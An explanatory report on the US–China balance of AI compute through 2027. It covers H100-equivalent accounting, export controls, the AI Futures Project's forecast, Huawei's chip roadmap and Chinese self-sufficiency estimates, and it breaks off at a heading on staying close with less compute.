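# Whether the United States will hold most AI compute through 2027, and whether China can catch up in time

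## How AI compute is counted and what the forecast covers

AI compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A country's supply of it limits how large a model its developers can train and how many users they can serve. American companies design most of the leading chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, and since 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China.

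In *Why America Wins*, published in 2025, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China about 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. The group expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027 and judged that China could not make its own chips quickly enough to matter by then.

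The forecast covers whether the United States will keep more than half of the world's AI compute until 31 December 2027, and whether China will catch up or come close by that date. Because other countries also hold chips, a US majority is a poor measure of how close China is. If the American share were 52 per cent, China might hold 10 per cent, with the remaining 38 spread over Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia, or it might hold 45 per cent, with almost nothing elsewhere. The United States could also lose its majority to rapid building in other countries, even if China added no compute.

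If the United States holds more than half of the world's AI compute, China cannot match its total. But catching up can also mean matching the United States in performance per chip or in compute added per year, and China could in principle do either while the United States still held most of the world's compute.

### The H100-equivalent

A plain count of chips misleads, because one new chip may do the work of several old ones. Analysts therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. The research group Epoch AI, whose estimates most of this debate relies on, explains the method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second (8-bit numbers are a compact format, now common in both training and running models), divides by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number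 of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

The H100's figure is 1,979 trillion operations per second. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI applied the method to this year's output of Nvidia and of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips:

| | Chips made in 2026 | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.88 million | about 0.6 |
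| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 23 million | about 3.9 |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is rated between six and seven times as fast, so Nvidia produces roughly 26 times as much compute. Counting only chips overstates Huawei's output, putting it at about a quarter of Nvidia's, when by rated speed it is below 4 per cent.

The AI Futures Project used a slightly different rule for its figures. In *Compute Forecast*, the chip supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) multiplied a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles, which gives the H100 a score of about 15,800 (1,979 times 8). For most chips the two rules give nearly the same answer, because a chip that handles numbers half as long usually handles twice as many of them. Dean also left out chips well below a quarter of the H100's performance.

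These counts measure only a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. A chip must also fetch the numbers it works on, and when memory delivers them too slowly, the arithmetic units sit idle. Huawei sells its current chip, the Ascend 950, in two versions with the same arithmetic silicon, so each counts as about half an H100. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data per second to and from memory, while the 950DT moves 4. The H100 moves 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so the 950DT has slightly more memory bandwidth than the H100 despite having about half its arithmetic speed.

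The size of the gap between the United States and China can depend heavily on how compute is measured. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's 2026 output would be nearly 200 times Huawei's in arithmetic but 71 times in memory bandwidth.

The unit also leaves out networking, which matters because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia connects 72 chips so that any one can reach any other at full speed. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting far more of them, up to 8,192 in a system due at the end of 2026, but messages between distant chips must cross shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI regards these large systems as the area where Huawei competes best, but Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well the systems work.

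Software also affects how much work a chip can do. On the same Nvidia hardware, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens (fragments of words) per second per chip with one program for serving models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

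Epoch AI has tried to account for some of these factors with a separate index of how many requests a chip can serve at once. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A Russian news report on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as its older H200, a much wider gap than the one between their arithmetic speeds. The index is still theoretical, and in a test with one large model the GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput.

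H100e leaves out bandwidth, which would narrow the American lead, and software, which would probably widen it. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance falls short of its H100e figure. The bandwidth correction is roughly a factor of three, so a 26-fold gap would still be very wide. H100e is therefore good enough for large comparisons between the two countries, but a poor guide to small differences between individual chips.

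The inputs are uncertain as well. Chipmakers rarely disclose exact sales, and in most of Epoch AI's ranges the high figure is about twice the low one. Even chip specifications can be in doubt. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports published speeds for the Ascend 910B, an older Huawei chip, ranging from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

### Installed stock and annual additions

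The installed stock is all the AI compute that exists at a given date. Annual additions are the compute that makers produce or deliver in a year. The distinction matters more for AI chips than for most machinery because annual additions are so large relative to the stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to 8 January 2026. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is larger, at 23 million H100e.

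Annual additions to the world's AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dean expected additions of 60 million H100e in 2027 and a total stock of 100 million at the end of that year, so more than half of the compute by then would be less than a year old. For 2026 he projected additions of 25 million from all makers. Nvidia alone nearly reaches that, and Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped another 2 million in the third quarter, so the world is probably adding compute faster than he assumed, though this does not by itself change any country's share.

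An old lead therefore quickly becomes less important, but it does not disappear at once. If one country has 75 units of compute and another has 15, and each adds 50 the following year, their totals become 125 and 65. The second country added as much as the first that year but still has only about half as much compute.

Epoch AI counts chips once they are delivered, which can be some time before a data centre switches them on, and it does not subtract retired chips. Its sales figures cover chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not those from smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of the AI compute that Chinese designers produce, so this gap is too small to change the overall picture.

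### Hosted, owned and used shares

There are three ways to assign a chip to a country. A hosted share counts chips by where they are located, an owned share by which companies own them, and a used share by who runs work on them. The results differ because companies rent computing power across borders. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses it.

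For example, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. Each chip counts toward Malaysia's hosted share, China's used share, and the owned share of the cloud partner's home country. If the partner were American, one chip would count for three countries. Epoch AI notes that such remote access is generally legal under US rules, with some restrictions on the purpose and the customer.

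Published figures for China depend on what is counted. Epoch AI's customs-based count, which goes by location, gives China about 10 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022, including chips it makes itself, and the United States 72 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. That ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, and neither figure includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. A full count of the compute China can use would have to include both. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by counting chips that are bought legally, smuggled in, made in China or accessed remotely.

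The forecast counts compute in more than one way. *Why America Wins* notes that a survey of AI supercomputers, sorted by location, agreed with its 15 per cent figure. Dean counted by owner and by user. For the end of 2024, he gave China's four largest technology companies 9 per cent of the world's compute as owners. He gave China 14 per cent as a user, assuming that Chinese customers were using about half of the compute owned outside the United States and China, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. The United States has a majority on any of these figures. The size of its lead over China depends on which share is used, so a claim that the forecast has been right or wrong about that lead means little unless it specifies the share.

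### What is in an AI chip and who makes it

The chip that buyers purchase is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it. Each stack is made of layers of ordinary memory silicon, and it holds data close to the logic die and delivers it quickly. The logic die and the memory rest on an interposer, a base layer with thousands of fine wires that connect them. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers now put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

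How much arithmetic a chip can do depends largely on its process node, the manufacturing generation that determines how densely transistors can be packed. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) will make Nvidia's newest chips on a process with about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, reaches 113 million. The gap exists mainly because SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) machines, which print the finest features. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and China cannot buy them. SMIC has to use older machines and print a single layer in several passes, which slows production and raises its cost.

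| Part or step | United States and partners | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, XMC |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | none |

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, and Epoch AI places Chinese HBM two generations behind the leaders. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that chips differ in how much memory, packaging and logic they need. A country can therefore have spare capacity for one part and still be unable to finish more chips. HBM is now the scarce part for Huawei.

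The table's two columns are not entirely separate. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so a chip's Chinese brand does not prove that China can make it alone.

### The export controls of 2022 to 2024

The US government used this supply chain to slow China down. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, it first blocked China's access to chips, then to the tools for making them, and then to the components for building those tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued the main rules.

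- 7 October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking items, as set out in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule also covers goods made abroad that are the "direct product" of US technology, a point that DLA Piper's *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022) stresses. This is how an American regulation can bind a Taiwanese factory.
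- 17 October 2023: BIS tightened the limits on AI chips, because the first version had still let China buy chips that could train models almost as well as the best. It also strengthened the controls on chipmaking equipment and added companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to special licensing, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.
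- 2 December 2024: BIS extended the controls to HBM for the whole of China, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) counts 24 types of manufacturing equipment, three software tools and 140 more Chinese companies among the additions.

BIS put the 2022 and 2023 rules into force before the public comment period ended, partly to prevent stockpiling, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit office. Chinese companies still stockpiled memory, gathering about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before the new limits took effect. Huawei has been building chips with them since. Further rules in 2025 and 2026 have changed which American chips China may buy.

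## The case that the United States keeps most AI compute through 2027

The AI Futures Project based its argument on these controls. Its scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027, with China three to six months behind the United States. Many readers thought this underestimated China, and the group wrote *Why America Wins* in reply.

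Despite the controls, China has obtained many chips since 2022 through loopholes and smuggling. The AI Futures Project assumed that smuggling would continue at about the same rate and that China would make more of its own chips, but still expected the split of 75, 15 and 10 per cent to last through 2027. The forecast therefore requires only that the controls remain about as effective as they were in early 2025.

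### How fast the world's stock grows

Dean's total of 100 million H100e for the end of 2027 is ten times the stock he estimated for March 2025, or growth of about 2.25-fold a year. He got this rate by multiplying two others. He expected chips to do 1.35 times as much arithmetic per unit of silicon area each year, and makers to produce 1.65 times as much area. He expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production. To get the 1.65 figure, he assumed that output of both would double each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. TSMC had plenty of room to make more logic dies, because AI chips took up at most 3 per cent of its two most advanced production lines in 2023.

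The actual stock has been a little below this path. Dean expected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, but The Decoder reported just over 15 million in January 2026. By May the stock had reached about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that the total doubles roughly every nine months. At that pace it would reach 80 to 90 million by the end of 2027.

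Spending on AI data centres has run ahead of Dean's forecast. He expected $600 billion worldwide in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the 2026 figure at almost $1 trillion. Compute has probably stayed more expensive than he expected. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that demand for chips has raised prices by more than better efficiency would have lowered them.

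On Dean's path, more than nine-tenths of the compute in place at the end of 2027 would have arrived after 2024, so whether the United States holds most of it depends almost entirely on who gets the new chips. Tenfold growth wouldn't change any country's share if every country grew at the same rate.

### From spending to shares

To estimate who would get them, the group looked at money. Public reports suggested that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. The group also estimated, tentatively, that the controls made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. *Why America Wins* does not multiply these two numbers, but together they give the ratio of American to Chinese additions:

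4 × 1.6 = 6.4 to 1

In 2024 the United States held 75 per cent of AI compute and China 15 per cent, a ratio of only 5 to 1. If the United States adds more than five times as much compute as China each year, China's share should fall. The table below shows the size of the fall for several price penalties. It starts from Dean's estimate of 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and follows his path to 100 million, assuming that other countries stay at 10 per cent and no chips are retired.

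| Extra cost of compute in China | US additions to Chinese additions | US share, end of 2027 | China's share, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 to 1 | 72% | 18% |
| 25% | 5 to 1 | 75% | 15% |
| 60% | 6.4 to 1 | 78% | 12% |
| 100% | 8 to 1 | 80% | 10% |

The group's forecast of unchanged shares matches a penalty of 25 per cent, which is more favourable to China than the group's own inputs imply. The last row is also plausible. The group noted that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked chips, needs about twice as much wafer and memory area as Nvidia's equivalent for the same performance, which might double the manufacturing cost. The United States keeps a wide majority in every row. China alone could end that majority only if Chinese companies added nearly as much compute as American ones over the three years.

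The multiplication is weak, however, because the 60 per cent compares what Chinese companies pay with what they would pay without sanctions, which may differ from what American companies pay. Costs also vary among American companies. Dean estimated that in 2024 Google, which designs its own chips, spent about $22,000 per H100e, while Microsoft, which bought almost entirely from Nvidia, spent $39,000.

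### Why the group's documents give China different shares

Dean's summary gives China about 12 per cent of the world's compute, while *Why America Wins* gives it 15. The 12 per cent covers only the compute that China would devote to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. His supplement contains three different Chinese shares:

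| China's share of the world's AI compute | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | 9% | 8% |
| Used by China for any purpose | 14% | 13% |
| Used by China to develop AGI | 2–3% | 12% |

The last row rises steeply because Dean assumed that China would put 90 per cent of its compute into AGI by the end of 2027, and 90 per cent of 13 is about 12. The 15 per cent in *Why America Wins* covers all advanced chips suitable for AI development. The closest figure in the supplement is the 14 per cent that China uses, so the two documents differ by only a point or two.

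Dean does not fully explain the 13 per cent. His rule for 2024 adds half of the compute owned outside both countries to the four companies' share, which would give only 8 plus half of 5, or 10.5 per cent. He mentions smuggled chips held by other Chinese companies, which may account for the rest, but does not say how many there are.

His figures show the American share by ownership rising from 82 to 87 per cent. For 2025, he took each large American company's announced investment, estimated how much would go to AI servers and divided that by the price of compute. Five companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI) would gain 9.7 million H100e out of 11 million produced worldwide. That leaves 1.3 million for all other buyers combined, less than the 1.65 million China alone would need for a 15 per cent share. The supplement's ownership figures are therefore less favourable to China than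 *Why America Wins* is.

In its later work, the group seems to expect China's share to grow modestly, though after 2027. The compute forecast for the *Europe 2031* scenario, which follows unpublished estimates by the AI Futures Project, projects that China's share will rise from about 11 per cent now to 15 per cent by 2031. It measures compute by electricity use, which overstates China's share of computing capacity because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Measured in H100e, the same source puts China's current share at about 5 per cent.

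### Chips, electricity and talent

Critics of the AI Futures Project had pointed to China's strengths in research and infrastructure, and some expected Chinese factories to make up for the missing foreign chips. The group answered that domestic chips would come too late. Huawei's supply of dies from TSMC would shrink as the controls tightened, and SMIC got fewer working dies from each wafer. The group did not expect China to make advanced chips in large numbers until at least the early 2030s.

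Chinese production is the least developed part of Dean's forecast. Commenters on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion of Huawei's system, argued over whether he had taken it into account, and one correctly replied that he had. But he says little beyond predicting large quantities of chips about three years behind Nvidia's. Although he bases his world total on the capacity of particular production steps, he does not estimate how many dies SMIC could make or how much memory China would have for them.

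The group argued that a country needs electricity only for the chips it has, and that the United States could probably find enough. Dean projected that AI would need about 60 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2027, 50 of them in the United States, or roughly 3.5 per cent of American generating capacity. Some evidence supports the idea that chips will run short before power does. CNAS quotes a Broadcom executive who calls TSMC's production capacity a bottleneck. The Carnegie Endowment is more worried about power. It says American projects move faster than those in most other countries but calls the lead fragile, because grid capacity, permits and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints.

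The group also doubted that China's researchers could compensate for a shortage of compute. It argued that research ideas leak quickly between companies and countries, and that the United States was probably ahead in algorithms. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so having more researchers helps less than it seems. This argument is about who will build the best models, so the United States could still hold most of the compute even if the group is wrong about talent.

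### What the forecast depends on

The group focused on 2027 and 2028 because it expected an intelligence explosion in those years, with AI systems doing AI research themselves and progress becoming much faster. It wrote that if this happened only in the 2030s, China would be in a strong position because it would have had time to build its own chip industry and could use its advantage in electricity.

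That condition matters more now than it did in April 2025. In a note added to *AI 2027* that November, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Their next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless the United States and China act to delay it. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again, but 2030 is still close to the period in which the group expects China to do better. The forecast for December 2027 could therefore be right but matter less than the group first thought.

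The lead after 2027 also depends on enforcement. The group thought strict controls could give the United States a strong lead in AI until 2035 or later, while weak ones would leave it with a slight lead in 2027 that would almost disappear by 2030. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, similarly argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading the controls and from training its models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from this policy. The think tank IFP wants to go further and ban all sales to China of the older lithography machines that SMIC uses to make AI chips.

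The forecast also leaves out a war over Taiwan, as a reader pointed out in a comment under *Why America Wins*. An invasion could stop production at TSMC, American companies' main source of new chips. Most of the compute in use at the end of 2027 will be new, so the chips American companies already have would not protect the American share for long if other countries could keep adding theirs.

### Other grounds for expecting the lead to last

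McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion in *China's AI Chip Deficit* without relying on any prediction about AGI. He multiplied the chip specifications that Nvidia and Huawei had published for the coming years by estimates of how many chips each would make. Because Huawei's output is uncertain, he used a median case, which was at the high end of public estimates, and an aggressive case with twice as many chips.

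| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei chips, median case | 0.4 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, aggressive case | 0.8 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's compute relative to Nvidia's, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei falls further behind Nvidia even as it increases chip production fivefold, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire estimated that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. In his median case, Huawei's output falls to 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is close to his aggressive case for that year.

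He counted only the chips that Nvidia and Huawei make. Including other chipmakers would probably widen the gap, since he estimates that Google's chips would add about 34 per cent to Nvidia's total and Cambricon's about 12 per cent to Huawei's. He also used advertised speeds, which probably favours Huawei. Because his calculation covers only production, it does not show how much compute China gets from abroad.

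McGuire also wrote that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. The gap is wider than the AI Futures Project's factor of four, though McGuire's figure covers whole data centres and a narrower group of companies. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they cannot buy enough chips. If he is right, the factor of four is partly a result of US export controls, and Chinese spending could rise quickly if Washington relaxed them.

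In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip with about the same arithmetic speed as the H100. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. By his figures, those chips would be only about 9 per cent of Nvidia's output. Sales on that scale would help China a great deal but still leave the United States with most AI compute.

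Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, accept more of the case for China. Writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, before Huawei published the plans that McGuire used, they found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap in computing power and data transfer. They still did not expect China to overtake the West, because of major supply bottlenecks. A more recent comparison in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* fits their view. It puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

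Near the end of 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimated that the United States had roughly 16 times as much compute as China, about three times the ratio in the AI Futures Project's forecast. It also found that the best Chinese models were only about six months behind the best American ones. *AI 2027* had predicted a lag of up to about six months, but with a much smaller compute gap. The United States may have kept more of the world's compute than the AI Futures Project expected without gaining a longer lead in AI.

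## The case that China is closing the gap sooner

Some people who think the AI Futures Project underestimates China expect Chinese factories to make enough AI chips for the country by about 2028. Others say that counting chips is misleading, because China can make up for weak chips by linking them into very large systems, improving its software and using cheap electricity. Still others think Chinese developers need much less compute than American ones to stay close. If so, China could keep up in AI even if the United States held 90% of the world's compute.

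### An early criticism of *AI 2027*

Huawei announced the CloudMatrix 384 a week after *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In an online discussion, one critic complained that the chip production section of Dean's supplement ignored China, and said this had made friends in South Korea take the forecast less seriously. Another participant thought the system mattered because it let China link hundreds of chips closely enough to run large reasoning models quickly. This participant estimated that Huawei had parts for about 1.1 million Ascend 910C chips, which together could compute as fast as 350,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In a single system, they would have matched the capacity planned for the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, by summer 2026. But Huawei had imported all the logic dies and memory, and nobody knew whether it could get more.

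One of the forecast's authors replied that it did count Chinese production, and that the CloudMatrix did not change the result because American companies had cheaper compute and much larger budgets, as the group had argued in *Why America Wins*. Much of the disagreement is about timing, since the author also gave China a very serious chance of overtaking the United States in both compute and AI capabilities after 2030. By then, China might have its own EUV machines and American companies might be short of power.

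### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei has since become more ambitious. On 17 September 2026 one of its rotating chairmen, Wang Tao, said that the Ascend 960DT would go on sale in the first quarter of 2027, several months early, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Two further generations are due in 2028 and 2029, and Huawei says each generation will have roughly twice the computing power of the one before. The current Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, so the roadmap implies the following:

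| Chip | Launch | H100e per chip, if each generation doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 1 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 2 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 4 |

Even if Huawei keeps to its schedule, its new chip in 2029 will only be about as fast as Nvidia's average chip in 2026, which counts as 3.9. The memory bandwidth of Huawei's chips should improve almost as quickly as their arithmetic speed. Epoch AI reports that Huawei plans to raise bandwidth from 4 terabytes per second on the 950DT to 14.4 on the 970.

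An earlier launch date does not show how many chips Huawei can make, and Wang did not explain how the company would overcome its manufacturing bottlenecks. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, telling customers that components were scarce. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Eric Xu, another rotating chairman, says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but he gave no sales figures, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. He also said Huawei had no plans for large exports because it could not meet demand at home.

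The best argument that China could increase production rapidly is its capacity to make logic dies. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them, and considered its own assumptions about yields conservative. *Escape Velocity* (2026), by the technology research firm Futurum, reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. Futurum expects China to have enough chips and memory by 2028 that further export controls would make little difference. But it does not expect Chinese chips to match Nvidia's Blackwell by then, and it agrees with Epoch AI that memory is what limits Huawei now.

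### What "self-sufficiency" measures

Several banks and research firms forecast that China will soon be largely self-sufficient in AI chips. Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告* (2025), a note for investors, expected Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI chip market to rise from 17 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2027. AIgazine reports figures from a Bernstein forecast that runs to 2028:

| | Chinese demand | Chinese output | Output as a share of demand |
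|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $37 billion | $16 billion | 43% |
| 2027 | $69 billion | $39 billion | 57% |
| 2028 | $88 billion | $91 billion | 103% |

Output would have to more than double in 2028 alone, after the forecast period ends. In *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a defence forum post, gotodistance summarises the same forecast and says Bernstein expects shortages to continue through 2026 and 2027.

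These percentages measure how much of China's own demand, in dollars, Chinese companies can meet, not China's share of the world's compute. By Futurum's figures, Nvidia earned $48.4 billion from data centres in the last quarter of 2025, more than Bernstein expects all Chinese AI chipmakers to produce in all of 2027. If Chinese companies bought 12 per cent of the world's new AI compute, all of it made in Chinese factories, China would be self-sufficient, but the United States could still have three-quarters of the total.

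Self-sufficiency measured by sales can also rise because China gets fewer foreign chips. Suppose Chinese companies buy 40 domestic chips and 60 foreign ones, a domestic share of 40 per cent. If foreign sales fall to 5, the share rises to 89 per cent, even though the companies are buying fewer than half as many chips in total.

Chinese suppliers may have gained share in their home AI chip market faster than expected in 2026. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by TrendForce, a market research firm, that they would have 50 per cent of that market this year. By August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that they would have nearly 90 per cent of the high-end market. The two figures may cover different chips, but TrendForce also found that Nvidia was struggling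 to get its H200 into China. Another TrendForce report, *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, describes a widening gap between the computing power China wants and what it can get.

Government targets can raise the domestic share in the same way. Shanghai wants Chinese companies to design or make 70 per cent of its data-centre chips by 2027, and Beijing's city government wants full independence by then, according to TrendForce's *China Accelerates AI Chip Independence Drive, Reportedly Aiming 70% Self-Sufficiency by 2027*. These targets give Chinese chipmakers reliable customers, which should help the chipmakers expand, but in the short run the targets mainly change which chips people buy.

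In *China's AI Accelerators*, an April 2026 Morgan Stanley note, Chan, Yu and colleagues expect China to reach 86 per cent self-sufficiency by 2030. The bank also expects chip supply to meet China's "core sovereignty needs" around 2028, according to GMT8 Press' *Morgan Stanley*, though that is presumably a lower standard than meeting all demand. Such estimates can change a great deal. The bank once cut its forecast of Chinese AI chip revenue by more than half because SMIC was getting too few working chips from its wafers, as Zafar reported in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

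Goldman Sachs is less optimistic, expecting China to make 410,000 advanced wafers a month in 2035, 34 per cent short of demand for 619,000, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*. Goldman's figures cover all chips made at 7 nanometres or below, including those for phones, so they do not directly contradict Bernstein's.

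### Larger systems, better software and cheap power

Huawei plans to make up for its weaker chips with even larger linked systems. Wang said Huawei's SuperPod technology would soon link as many as 100,000 Ascend chips. The company's largest "superclusters" can hold up to a million, according to The Indian Express, and it has shipped more than 1,000 smaller systems to over 370 customers.

Linking chips into large systems can let one developer train a larger model and reduce the time that chips spend waiting for data, but it does not increase a country's total H100e. Nvidia's 2026 output is about 26 times Huawei's, so even if every Huawei chip always ran at its full rated speed, Nvidia's chips would have to run at less than 4 per cent of theirs for the two companies' chips to do the same amount of computing. Large systems are therefore more likely to help a leading Chinese laboratory than to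 close the gap between the two countries' totals.

Chan and colleagues base a different argument on cost. They think that Chinese chips are about two generations behind American ones, but that better packaging, networking and software are narrowing the effective gap. They estimate that Chinese chips cost 30 to 60 per cent less to buy and run than the Nvidia chips available in China, and that the best ones produce 50 to 150 per cent more tokens per second than Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with export controls. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, told the bank that they would use domestic chips if the cost per token was competitive.

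This is a good reason to expect Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but it is weak evidence of how those chips compare with the ones American companies use. In the same estimates, the H200 produces 5,899 tokens per second and no Chinese chip produces more than 2,063. The comparison also excludes Blackwell. Morgan Stanley warns that it does or seeks business with companies it covers.

Huawei's customers are helping it with software. DeepSeek has released open-source programming tools for Ascend chips and is helping to design future ones, according to Yeniçağ's *DeepSeek ve Huawei yapay zeka çip tasarımında güçlerini birleştiriyor*. But DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips more for running finished models. Futurum expects Nvidia's software advantage to last until about 2028 for running models and 2030 for training them.

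Huawei also argues that Nvidia's lead will shrink because every chipmaker is approaching the same physical limits. Its alternative to making transistors smaller is LogicFolding, which stacks circuits vertically, as The Next Web reports in *Huawei scientist says Nvidia will soon hit the same chip wall*. The technique can raise transistor density by 53.5 per cent without a newer manufacturing process, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited in Al Bayan's *هواوي تتجاوز القيود الأمريكية بتقنية جديدة للرقائق*. Huawei already uses LogicFolding in a phone chip, but AI chips are much larger and hotter. Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip to use it until 2030, which would be too late to affect the forecast for 2027.

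Electricity could help China close the gap because China has enough power to run less efficient chips, while American companies may end up with chips they cannot power. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cites a BloombergNEF forecast that China will add more than 3.4 terawatts of generating capacity by 2030, nearly six times as much as the United States. But JPMorganChase says that China cannot yet make advanced chips in the volumes it needs, and cites estimates that up to 80 per cent of its data centres may be idle as a result. Extra power does not help China much until it has more chips, though a power shortage could still slow the United States.

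### Staying close with less compute

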